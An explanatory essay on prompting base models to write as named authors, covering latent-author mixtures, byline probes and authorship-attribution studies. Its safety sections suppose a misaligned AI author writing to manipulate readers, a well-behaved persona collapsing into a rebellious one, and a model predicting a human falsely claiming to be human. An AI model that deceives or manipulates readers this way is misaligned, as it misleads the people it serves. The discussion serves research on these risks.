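# Prompting base models to write as named human authors and trusted institutions

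## Why ask a model to predict a human author

Prompting a base model to write as a named author means giving it the opening of a document that looks like that person's work and letting it continue. A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, using a very large collection of books, articles, code and web pages. It hasn't had the later training that makes an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. If the opening looks like the work of a careful researcher, an accurate prediction of the rest should look like careful research. The opening can also look like the work of a journal or an organization. Some AI safety researchers have hoped to use this method to get useful work from very capable models while keeping that work close to what a human would have written.

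### Completing a document

People who have only used assistants tend to expect any language model to respond to a request. For a base model, though, a request is just the first line of some document, and its output is a guess at what comes next in documents that begin that way. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose someone wants to know why trees planted along streets die younger than trees in parks, and types:

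> Please explain why street trees die younger than trees in parks.

An assistant would answer. A base model might answer too, since plenty of web pages consist of a question and a reply. It might just as well produce question 2 of a school worksheet, or a forum user complaining that nobody replied last time. Now the same question as the opening of a signed article:

> **Why Street Trees Die Young**
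>
> by Ines Corbett, municipal arborist
>
> A lime tree planted in a pavement seldom lives as long as a lime tree in a park. The main reason is

An explanation is by far the most likely continuation here, even though nobody has asked for one. It should also sound like an arborist writing for the public, because the title, the first sentence and the byline (the line that names the author) all suggest that kind of writer. If the byline had named a nine-year-old, the best prediction would have been a nine-year-old's explanation, including the mistakes a child that age would make.

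Real models do behave like this. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting. The model closed the quotation mark and continued with the settings of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code, apparently because the line looked like a field in such a file. Opus 4.6 is an assistant, not a base model, but in the researchers' experience assistants revert to base-model behaviour without chat formatting.

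A title alone can lead a model to predict unhelpful text. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The alignment problem is how to make AI systems do what people intend. The continuation opened with an expression of regret that no single solution exists, followed by a discussion of what a solution might involve. That is a fair guess at what a paper with such a title would contain. This model also had some training beyond prediction, but the researchers thought its base version treated the title the same way.

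The blog Astral Codex Ten retold a related story in January 2023. A user asked a GPT model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The blog's explanation was that the model had first been completing a text about the question, and that the second prompt changed the implied speaker to a clever AI answering it.

### Observations, not facts

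Whatever the user supplies is a *conditional*, an observation that the continuation has to fit. The term comes from probability theory, where a conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. Hubinger and colleagues describe a prompt as a way to sample from a counterfactual world in which that exact text appeared in the training data. Prompts are the main kind of conditional, but further training on chosen examples can also act as one.

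An observation can change a model's inferences about earlier events as well as later ones. If someone digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably in the ground yesterday. Similarly, an expert remark in the third paragraph of an article changes the odds on who wrote the first. These inferences also depend on the information the model already has. One of the paper's examples is that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, but a model trained on text saying he grew up in the Bay Area might find an earthquake more likely. A byline should work similarly, so the same name can support quite different guesses in two models.

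Hubinger and colleagues explain what a model can and cannot condition on with an example from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and others. In the example, a system predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. The camera would show the same thing whether the diamond stayed in place or a thief took it and left a screen in front of the lens with a picture of the diamond on it. Even a perfect forecast of the camera's images therefore doesn't distinguish the safe diamond from the stolen one.

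A language model has access to the world only through the procedure that produced its training data. Events happen, people write about some of them, some of that writing reaches the internet, and a developer scrapes it, filters it and splits it into the units the model processes. The model learns to predict the resulting text. To do this well, it needs some internal account of the world the text came from, including who writes what and why. The things it has to infer include a document's date and author.

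Hubinger and colleagues speak of *observation conditionals* because a user can show the model a page with the words "New York Times" at the top, but can't directly give it the fact that the newspaper published the page. They would rather condition on an article being observed at nytimes.com than on the newspaper's name, because a web address recorded by whoever collected the data is harder to fake than a few words in the text. Even the address is only an observation, which someone could have faked or mislabelled. Users can condition on facts only indirectly, by choosing observations that would be hard to explain if the facts were otherwise.

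*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting training data so that "someone claimed x", with author, venue and date attached, has a different form from "x is true". Most ordinary text would be entered as claims. The factual form would be for direct measurements, executed computations, proven statements and hypotheses whose probability the system has to estimate. Under this scheme, Ines Corbett's byline would presumably be entered as a claim of authorship, and one could ask separately how probable it is that she wrote the article. The paper sets out requirements for the rewriting step but no finished algorithm. An ordinary base model's training data has no such notation, so the model receives the byline, the article and any lie about either as the same kind of text.

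### From a simulated researcher to a human one

The idea of using prediction this way for safety work predates the 2023 paper. The 2022 post *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, written under Hubinger's mentorship, analyses the strategy and credits it to Janus, a writer on language models. The proposal is to describe a world containing a superhuman alignment researcher, let the model predict what that researcher writes, and use the result to speed up alignment research or even finish it.

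That post's argument for safety is that a predictive model ranks outcomes by how likely they are, while an optimizer ranks them by how well they serve a goal. If the model is conditioned on someone wanting a lot of paperclips, the likely continuation is that the person goes to a shop. A continuation in which a machine turns everything in reach into paperclips, a standard example in the literature on AI risk, is far less likely.

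A reader commented under the post that "simulating a world" sounds like fixing a feature of the model's internal picture of reality, so that the researcher really is there and really is well-meaning. A prompt such as "You are a very smart and human-aligned researcher" only adds a sentence to the input, and the commenter thought the difference mattered for judging whether the output is safe. The post's author replied that the post had meant prompting, and that with a powerful enough model, prompts that seem similar to us should give similar results if they really do represent similar worlds. That condition may not hold, because the earlier distinction between observation and fact also applies to a person, and a prompt can describe a researcher as well-meaning without making it true in the world the model simulates.

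Hubinger and colleagues kept the strategy, but their basic proposal is to predict the most useful *human* output available and avoid predicting AI systems. They think that text written only by humans, even rare and unlikely ones, is probably fairly safe to sample from, and that nobody can say the same of text written by AIs. Some present or future AI might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and might write to manipulate its readers. An accurate prediction of that AI's text would reproduce the manipulation.

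This can go wrong even if the predicting model is not brilliant. The paper compares the model to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Trusting that researcher's advice would be a bad idea, even though they have only human abilities. By this reasoning, an ordinary chatbot prompt is already a request to predict an AI, because the model has to continue the text after "AI:". The question about the super-smart AI is also such a request, even though it improved the answer.

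The premise about human writing needs more argument than it gets. Humans write frauds, propaganda and malicious code, and a base model has learned from all of it. The premise is easier to defend as a comparison between human and AI authors. Readers have long experience of human deceit, and human ability limits the deceptions a human author can plan. An AI author may be able to plan deceptions that no human could.

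The safety of predicting human authors matters little unless their work is also useful. Hubinger and colleagues use alignment research as their running example, though they expect the same problems with any task of similar difficulty. They put the method's upper limit at what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, say five years. The method fails above that limit because a model asked for work that no conceivable human society could do will almost certainly predict an AI doing it. In 2023 they hoped that work within the limit would be enough to align the next, stronger generation of models, and they did not claim that the method would scale indefinitely.

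Predicting a human author also creates a more everyday problem. If asked, a model that predicts a helpful human will claim to be human, which is true of the predicted person but not of the system producing the text. The paper suggests predicting humans who are pretending to be AIs, or having a second model reword the output, but notes that either fix could make the conditional strange enough that the model predicts AI authors again.

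All of this assumes that training a model to predict produces a predictor, rather than an agent that predicts only while doing so serves its own aims. The evidence for this assumption has strengthened. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (late 2025), Hubinger judged that purely predictive training had kept producing predictors even as models were scaled up a great deal. He had estimated a 5–10% chance of a catastrophic problem from training that produces such an agent instead, and he lowered that estimate to 1–5%. This is one researcher's judgment. It also leaves open which author the model will predict, which matters because a model with no aims of its own can still write out the plans of an author who has them.

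### The persona selection model

The most developed recent version of the underlying idea is the *persona selection model*, which Marks and colleagues published at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They don't claim the idea is new, and they list Janus, as well as Hubinger and colleagues, among those who had it earlier. A *persona* here is a character that a language model can simulate, which may be a real person, a fictional figure, or a real or imagined AI system.

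The formal statement in *The persona selection model* has four parts, and only the first is about base models. It holds that training on prediction teaches a model a distribution over personas, that is, a large repertoire with some more probable than others. The remaining parts concern assistants:

- Later training works like evidence about one particular character, the Assistant. Each example raises the probability of the versions of the Assistant that would have given that response and lowers the others.
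- The outcome is still a distribution, so the context of a conversation continues to affect which version appears.
- The character of the Assistant largely determines how the finished product behaves.

Most of the evidence in the post concerns its claims about assistants, and so do the main doubts. Later training might create goals that belong to no persona, and the post's account might not hold after much heavier training of that kind. Neither doubt applies to a base model, which has had no such training.

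In one experiment that bears directly on base models, researchers wrote a message in which a coin toss would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and stopped the text just before the result. In the example they print, the assistant version continued with the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, the underlying base model typically gave each side about 50%, as an unbiased predictor of a coin toss should. This counts against a hidden preference in the base model, at least on this narrow question. The experiment did not test how faithfully the model would write as a particular arborist.

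The persona picture focuses on characters, but Hubinger and colleagues think it implausible that a capable model simulates only the author of a text, because what people write depends so heavily on their surroundings. Marks and colleagues similarly note that continuing a short story about two rival coworkers means modelling both the coworkers and the story's implicit author. A signed article can have the same structure, since the Ines Corbett named in the byline may be the author or a character written by another author.

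The main difficulty with named-author prompts is that a model can give low probability to the named person having written the text. The line "by Ines Corbett" would appear on an article she wrote, but it could also appear on a parody, a test prompt that somebody typed into a language model, or a piece that an AI wrote and she signed. If the rest of the text fits one of those origins better than it fits an article written by Corbett, an arborist, a good predictor will continue it as that kind of text, even with her name at the top.

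## How a name in the prompt changes the prediction

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) gave an early account of what names do in a prompt, based on their work with GPT-3. Someone with a moral question could write paragraphs setting out what a good answer should consider, or could ask the model how Mahatma Gandhi, Ayn Rand or the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky would answer, each of whom comes with a set of views and assumptions. Reynolds and McDonell called such a figure a *memetic proxy*, a compact stand-in for an intention that would take a long time to spell out.

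On this account, a name selects a way of writing but doesn't determine who is writing. The same paper compares GPT-3 to "a superposition of authors". The model's output covers the ways that *any* person might have continued the prompt, a much wider range than the ways one particular person would.

### A mixture of possible authors

This idea has a standard form in probability theory. Let b be the prompt with its byline, x a possible continuation, and a a *latent author*, meaning one possible unseen source of the text. Then:

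> p(x | b) = Σₐ p(a | b) × p(x | a, b)

The left side is the probability of the continuation x given the prompt b. The term p(a | b) is the probability that source a is behind a document that opens this way. The term p(x | a, b) is the probability that this source, having produced the opening, would continue with x. The sign Σₐ means we add up the products over every possible source.

For the article on street trees signed by the invented arborist Ines Corbett, the possible sources include:

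- Corbett herself
- a parodist, or someone else imitating her
- a person quoting her, such as a reviewer whose own comments begin in the next paragraph
- a novelist with an arborist among the characters
- an AI, with or without Corbett's knowledge

If the model assigns a 90% probability to Corbett being the author, about nine in ten continuations should be text she might have written, but the rest will also appear under her name.

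By Bayes' rule, the starting probability of a source a given an opening b, p(a | b), is proportional to p(a) × p(b | a). A source starts with a high probability if it is common in the training data and likely to produce that opening.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of mixture to explain how a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues argue that documents stay coherent over long stretches, so a model learns in training to infer a hidden *concept* behind each one, such as "short biography". The examples in the prompt make one concept much more probable than the others, and the model continues the text to fit it. A latent author can play the same role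 as a concept. The match isn't exact, because the paper's concepts are sets of transition probabilities in a simple statistical model of text. Nobody has shown that a base model stores a list of authors and adds up their predictions, and the formula describes only what an ideal predictor would output.

### How each paragraph changes the odds

The prompt sets only the starting shares, and each new paragraph is further evidence about the source. The update multiplies each source's share by the probability that this source would have written the new paragraph, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The result is the *author posterior*, the probabilities of the possible authors given all the text so far. The update depends only on the ratios between the sources' probabilities of writing the new paragraph, and the ratio for any two sources is a *likelihood ratio*.

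Suppose the model starts at 90% for Corbett, 7% for a human imitator and 3% for an AI. Each new paragraph fits the imitator and the AI four times as well as it fits Corbett, perhaps because it uses her favourite phrases more often than she does. After one paragraph the weights are 90, 28 and 12, so Corbett's share falls to 90/130, or about 69%.

| Paragraphs added | Ines Corbett | Human imitator | AI |
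|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| 1 | 69% | 22% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 45% | 19% |
| 3 | 12% | 61% | 26% |

A ratio of four is modest evidence, but the ratios from three such paragraphs multiply to 64. The model's probability that Corbett wrote the text can fall close to zero while the odds between the imitator and the AI stay at seven to three, because nothing in the example distinguishes those two.

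Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for their artificial setting. The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, provided the two are *distinguishable*. Their predictions must differ by more than the error caused by the prompt's odd format. The format is odd because the prompt jumps from one person's nationality to another person, while a real biography goes on to the same person's occupation. When the concepts were too similar to meet this condition, longer examples still reduced the expected error.

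The condition matters for bylines. A clumsy parodist is easy to tell from Corbett after a page or two, but a very good imitator writes nearly the same text as she would, so more text of the same kind may never distinguish them.

### Why the average stays where it began

Readers might conclude from the table that any long text will drift away from its named author. *The Waluigi Effect Mega-Post*, a widely read 2023 essay, similarly argued that a chatbot playing a well-behaved character (a "luigi") will eventually collapse into the rebellious opposite (a "waluigi"), because a single line of bad behaviour reveals the waluigi and nothing can undo that.

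Readers replied with a toy calculation. Suppose a luigi always prints A, a waluigi prints A or B with equal chance, and the two start out equally probable. Every A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi, so the next letter becomes less likely to be B. As the output gets longer, the chance that it contains a B approaches 50%, the waluigi's starting probability. The essay's author conceded that the original argument was sloppy.

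The general result takes a few lines to derive. Suppose the continuation comes exactly from the model's own distribution, p(x | b). Take the author posterior after each possible continuation, and average these posteriors, weighting each by the probability of its continuation:

> Σₓ p(x | b) × p(a | b, x)
>
> = Σₓ p(x | b) × [ p(a | b) × p(x | a, b) / p(x | b) ]
>
> = p(a | b) × Σₓ p(x | a, b)
>
> = p(a | b)

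The second line applies Bayes' rule. The p(x | b) terms then cancel, and the last sum equals one because it adds up source a's probabilities for every possible x. So the expected posterior equals the starting one. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

The Corbett example follows this rule once we include the paragraphs missing from the table. Suppose 20% of Corbett's own paragraphs overuse her favourite phrases, compared with 80% of the rivals' paragraphs. The model will produce such a paragraph 26% of the time, and her share will fall to 69%. The other 74% of the time it will produce a plainer paragraph, and her share will rise to 97%. The average is still 90%. Three overdone paragraphs in a row, as in the table, would appear in only about 6% of samples.

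Individual samples can move away from 90% even though the average stays constant. Another reader of the Waluigi essay worked through an example with two programs that print strings of bits. Sampling one bit at a time and updating the odds after each gave the same result as picking one program at the start and keeping it throughout. By the same logic, a thousand exact continuations of the Corbett prompt would contain about 900 by Corbett, 70 by the imitator and 30 by the AI, in line with the 3% the model gave the AI in its first guess.

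If the average does move, the cause must be something other than exact sampling. It may be the sampling rule, since users often set a model to favour the most probable words. In the example, always taking the more probable kind of paragraph would raise Corbett's share to 97% and then 99%, without any new information about who she is. Editing can also shift the average, because an editor's sentences don't come from the model's distribution. So can generating several versions and keeping the best.

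A limited context window has a similar effect, and the Waluigi essay's critics allowed that the essay could be right on this point. A language model can only take in a certain length of text at once. In a very long document, the earliest evidence for the well-behaved character drops out, so the probability of the other character can't keep falling. The byline in a named-author prompt is near the top, so it would be among the first things to drop out.

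Finally, the model's own text can be subtly wrong. The post *Instruction Tuning and Autoregressive Distribution Shift* points out that during training, every unfamiliar detail in a text comes from outside the model, so the model learns to treat such details as information. When it generates text, it makes up the details itself but still updates on them as if they came from outside. If it invents a survey of 400 lime trees for Corbett's article, it will treat the survey as real in the paragraphs that follow.

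Hubinger and colleagues also worry that if a model is better at recognizing machine-written text than at avoiding it, its own output could lead it to predict that an AI is writing. They had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article on the future of AI, and it ended with a line crediting "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the top instead, the model gave the name Sophia. The text generated before the closing credit may have shifted the prediction towards an AI author. But the researchers also suggest that a credit line at the end could be more typical of AI-written articles, and this model had training beyond prediction that may have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

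### The parts of a named-author prompt

Exact sampling leaves the average unchanged, so most of the steering toward the named author has to come from the prompt. Reynolds and McDonell advised making a prompt *inconsistent* with unwanted continuations as well as consistent with the wanted one. In terms of the mixture, each part of the prompt helps to the extent that the named author would be more likely than a rival to write it.

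Their own test used translation from French. With the standard prompt, GPT-3 often continued with another French sentence instead of translating. That prompt scored 18.7 on BLEU, which measures closeness to reference translations, with the larger of two model versions. A bare layout with the labels "French:" and "English:" scored 33.3, and a prompt describing a "masterful French translator" scored 32.9. On the smaller version, the translator prompt scored somewhat higher than the layout, 26.5 to 23.5. Most of the gain seems to have come from ruling out continuations other than a translation, which the layout could do without mentioning a translator.

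A full named-author prompt for Corbett might include a title, her name, her job, a date, the layout of a trade magazine and passages from her earlier columns. These parts don't all make the same alternative explanations of the text less likely.

The title mainly sets the subject and the genre. The plain title "Why Street Trees Die Young" makes parody and fiction less likely. A grander title can make them more likely. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious prompt or an April Fools' Day post. A title does little to indicate whether the writer is Corbett, another arborist, or an AI writing about trees.

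The byline distinguishes Corbett from other arborists who write under their own names, but it barely distinguishes her from an impersonator or an AI ghostwriter. Either would put her name at the top just as reliably as she would, so the likelihood ratio between her and either of them is close to one.

An affiliation or job title identifies which Ines Corbett is meant, and indicates what sort of person she is if she isn't in the model's training data. It makes her namesakes less likely, along with other possible authors who wouldn't include such a dull detail. Too much praise backfires, though. "The Waluigi Effect" gives the example of Jane, a character with an IQ of 9000. It argues that a model will treat her as fictional, and that supposed geniuses in fiction often do stupid things. Adding that the story is completely true doesn't help, because that sentence is also part of the story.

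A date can weaken the explanation that an AI wrote the text, because language models wrote very little of the prose published in, say, 2014. This only works if the model treats the date as genuine. Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, even when the text had no obvious clues to the year. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snowy weather in New York dated July. Current models are much more capable and may not make these mistakes, but the test still shows that a date can change a model's judgment of a text without the model using the date sensibly.

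The venue's format, such as its issue numbers, section headings and reference style, makes it less likely that the text is a casual parody. It also makes it less likely that the text is a prompt somebody typed into a language model, since people seldom type out a whole magazine page. Hubinger and colleagues worry about that possibility because a model that recognizes a prompt may continue it with more prompt. The format is weak evidence that the text wasn't written by an AI, because copying a layout is easy. A recorded web address would be stronger evidence.

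Earlier passages by the author give the model the most information. They show how Corbett argues, how long her sentences are and what she leaves out, and they make it much less likely that someone has attached her name to text in another style. They also sharpen p(x | a, b), the prediction of what Corbett herself would write next. They do less to rule out a skilled imitator, who would have read the same columns. Several excerpts by one person on a page also look more like an anthology, a review or a prompt than a new article by her. Xie and colleagues found the same format problem with their lists of examples. A natural arrangement, such as consecutive columns in one magazine, probably reduces this problem.

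### Where real models depart from the formula

The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that the right concept is among those it can infer. Their experiments used a small synthetic dataset. Real models only roughly follow Bayesian inference, and researchers have measured some of the deviations.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models the results of 50 random yes-or-no trials and had them continue the series. Results that a model generates itself contain no new information, so on average its prediction for the last new trial should match its prediction for the first. Most of the models roughly passed this test over 25 new trials but failed more often over 100. GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, possibly because both later models had been through assistant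 training, which would be mildly encouraging for the use of base models. The test doesn't apply directly to articles, because the order of paragraphs matters and the order of these trials doesn't. Still, the results suggest that a model's estimate of something fixed, such as who is writing, could drift as it processes its own output.

Newer work suggests that some of this drift is temporary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had small assistant models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their previous answers in view. In the plotted example, the probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. But on one set of common-sense questions, the answers from this procedure were 50% accurate, against 78% when the model answered once. Starting the series with five answers drawn independently from the ordinary prompt reduced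 the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%.

Drift can also favour one direction. *Martingale Score* (2025) reports that when language models reason about a question, their starting belief consistently predicts how it will change, and they tend to move further towards the opinion they already had. If beliefs about authorship behave like this, a latent author that the model favours early would gain more probability than the text justifies.

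The size of each update can also be wrong. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 128 answers typical of a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely the next answer was to fit. Behaviour changed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, as Bayes' rule predicts, but N examples counted for less than N times as much as one. In the researchers' formula, the log odds equal a constant for the starting belief plus a term proportional to N^(1−α), where α is a discount. Across five personas, and including tests that directly changed the model's internal activations, the formula's predictions on held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average behaviour.

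With a discount like this, the probability of Corbett would fall more slowly. If α were one half, a value picked only for illustration, three paragraphs would count as about 1.7 paragraphs of evidence. Corbett's probability after the third would still be about 45%, compared with 12% under exact updating. These experiments used assistant models of seven to nine billion parameters and simple yes-or-no personas, so the discount for real authors in a large base model could be quite different.

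Rare names are a problem even for a perfect predictor. If the training data contain nothing by Ines Corbett, the model can infer little from her name beyond her likely sex and background. The prediction for "Corbett" then depends mostly on her job title and is close to an average over municipal arborists. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, a proposal for measuring what models infer about writers, claims that models can often identify an author from as little as a paragraph, but only if the author is publicly known and has a substantial body of work. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, according to *Truesight*, a proposal for a benchmark of the same ability.

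A famous name gives the model much more text to draw on, but famous people also attract more imitators. Many people have parodied Gandhi or made up quotations for him, while few would bother to do either to a municipal arborist. So the writers a model can imitate best probably also have the largest share of imitators in the mixture.

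## Measuring who the model thinks is writing

A base model doesn't print its guess about the author, but a user can get at part of that guess by making the model predict a byline. The procedure is short:

1. Take a text and remove the author's name.
2. Add a line at the end that a name would naturally complete, such as "Author:" or "comment by".
3. Read the probability of each possible next token instead of letting the model write on. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in which a model reads and writes text.
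4. Add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could start the person's name, since one name may have several spellings.

The probabilities usually come as natural logarithms, so a log-probability of −0.167 means e^−0.167, or about 85%. If a token could begin many people's names, as "Daniel" could, the user can add it to the text, read the probabilities for the surname, and multiply the probabilities together.

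Janus ran this probe on GPT-4-base, the base model behind GPT-4, using two comments on the same online post. One was by gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes a lot about language models, and the other was by Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher. Each prompt was the comment followed by a new line with the words "- comment by". After gwern's comment, the token "gw" had a probability of 84.6% and "G" had 7.5%. Both nearly always continue as some spelling of gwern, so the name's total probability was about 92%. After Barnes's comment, "Beth" was the fourth most likely token at about 6%, behind "adam", "ev" and "Daniel".

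The 6% result is low, but it looks better when compared with the probability of the same name after the other comment. Janus also ran the prompts on davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff.

| Model and token | After gwern's comment | After Barnes's comment | Ratio in favour of the true author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-base, "gw" | 84.6% | 2.4% | about 35 |
| GPT-4-base, "Beth" | 0.005% | 5.9% | about 1,100 |
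| davinci-002, "gw" | 1.3% | 0.3% | about 4 |
| davinci-002, "Beth" | 0.003% | 0.01% | about 4 |

Barnes's comment made her name about 1,100 times as likely, but the ratio doesn't show whether her style or her subject caused the increase, and few people on that forum write about that subject. Gwern is also an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments there. Even so, the weaker model's probabilities, though tiny, moved in the right direction.

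The probe predicts a byline, which is a serious limitation for named-author prompts because several latent authors can share one. If the probe gave 92% for "Ines Corbett" after an article on street trees, the model could still assign a high probability to an AI having written the article. Detecting a hidden AI author requires a question about what kind of author wrote the text.

### The "AI writer" sample

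Hubinger and colleagues used a probe of roughly this kind on text-davinci-002, which they set to always choose the most probable token. The model completed "This article was written by" with "an AI writer" when the words came at the end of an article it had written, but with "Sophia" when they came at the top.

Moving the question to the bottom might have made the model answer "an AI writer" whatever the article was like. Its instruction training, which teaches a model to respond to requests, could also have pushed it towards that answer.

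The sample has other weaknesses. Because it shows only the top answer, a rise in the probability of an AI author from 49% to 51% would look the same as a rise from 1% to 99%. Sophia is also the name of a well-known humanoid robot, so the first answer may not have been a human name. When the researchers reran the same prompts later, they got different outputs.

More runs could separate these explanations. If the closing sentence were placed under newspaper articles from 2010 and the model still answered "an AI writer", the likely cause would be the position of the question or the instruction training. Running the same pair of prompts on a base model would remove the instruction training, and reading the probabilities would show how large the shift was.

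### Naming the author of unpublished writing

Most of the recent tests used assistants and asked them to name the writer. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished draft about the television series *Servant of the People*. Claude named Piper, while ChatGPT named Matt Yglesias and Gemini named Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers. Piper had used incognito mode with no stored memory. Claude gave the same answer when a friend tried it on his own computer and when Piper used the API, the interface for developers.

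Claude also named Piper from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes the columnist Megan McArdle on a similar test. To name her, Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words of an old romance novel, 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel, and as few as 124 words of a eulogy.

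The method failed on Piper's friends who publish little under their own names. For one of them, Claude guessed two other people from the same private chat channel, one of whom was Piper. Friends pick up each other's writing habits, so a model may recognize the group and then guess the member with the most text online. Piper also found the models' explanations for their correct answers mostly worthless. One was that effective altruists famously love the film in the review, which Piper doubted.

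Readers of The Argument suggested ways the result could mislead. Piper often plays this guessing game with new models, so the training data might link the game itself to Piper's name. Another reader kept getting names from a list of favourite writers saved in their account settings, and got Piper every time after deleting the list. The wording of the test also matters. In the prompt for the film review, Piper announced a series of tests in identifying authors, and people who set such tests probably choose their own writing or a famous author's.

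A controlled study from November 2026 addresses many of these doubts. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected 18,677 human-signed texts that were either private or newer than the models' training data. They gave each model one text at a time, with no web search and no list of candidates. They mostly used APIs because, in an early run, a command-line version of Claude had quoted the account holder's email address as a reason for its answer.

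The largest set was 15,136 confidential reviews for the 2020 machine learning conference ICML. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 49%, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. So the differences between models that Piper saw are real. Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the authors of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

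To test how well the topic alone identifies a paper's authors, the researchers took 34 recent papers and asked Opus 5.5 to name two people who work on each problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model reached 76%. The topic therefore explains much of the model's accuracy but not all of it, though some of the extra accuracy from the full text could come from technical content rather than style.

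Familiarity with the writer mattered most. The researchers separately asked Opus 5.5 to rate its familiarity with each person, giving only a name or username. It identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as unknown. The byline probe will therefore be of little use for someone like Ines Corbett. A model could be predicting the right sort of arborist and still give her name almost no probability, because it has no basis for ranking her name above any other.

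In another test, Opus 5.5 imitated the comments of particular Reddit users, given only the username and the forum, and then had to name the author of each imitation. For 45% of the 166 accounts that it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the real user. When AI text didn't imitate anybody, the models rarely attributed it to the person who signed it. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled 770 of 1,559 public peer reviews as AI-generated, and the models named the signer for only 1–4% of those. The name probe may therefore react to AI ghostwriting in an AI's usual style but miss a skilled impersonation.

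These accuracy figures measure what a model can work out about the author, which may be more than what influences its next word. Assistants can reason at length before they answer. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. A base model continuing an article has no such reasoning step unless the document includes one. The single-token reading from GPT-4-base is therefore a closer measure of the author posterior that affects the continuation, though it covers only two comments.

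### Asking whether the author is human

Desai and colleagues also tested the more general ability to tell whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones, matching Pangram. Mixed authorship was harder. On a smaller sample, Fable 5.2 made no mistakes on human prose but recognized AI prose only 81% of the time when the ideas came from a person. In some of those documents, an AI had changed only a few words.

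Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a document must be human because it dated from before language models. On documents that combined human ideas with AI prose, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80% to 35% when it gave this reason. But changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 altered at most four of its verdicts on prose and four on ideas, no more than rerunning the same prompt did. The verdicts may have rested on other features even when Opus 5.5 cited the date.

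Base models do much worse at this question, at least in one study. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six openly available base models and their assistant versions on German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Assistant training made the answers less sensitive on average.

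The two studies don't really conflict. Desai and colleagues got their best results from the most capable assistants, on documents averaging 751 words, and the models had to set out their evidence first. Laubrock's chat messages stopped after 25 words. In pilot work with those messages, Claude Opus 4.6 called at most 14% of its own messages AI, and GPT-5.4 at most 7%. Opus's confidence ratings still separated AI messages from human ones better than chance. This is a good reason to read probabilities, because a model that almost always answers "human" may still give AI texts a slightly higher probability of being AI than it gives human texts.

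Laubrock also confirmed that training can confound a model's answer to "human or AI?" Adding only 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's assistant training improved its answers on newspaper and textbook material but reversed them on the chats.

The form of the question also affects the results. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six assistants three exam answers by people aged 17, 28 and 45. When asked to match the answers to the three ages, Claude Fable 5 placed the teenager's correctly in 33 of 36 trials. When asked to estimate the age without any options, it came close enough in only 26% of trials. The drop is partly because the open question is harder. But "human or AI?" is also a forced choice, so a correct answer may reflect little more than ruling out the other option.

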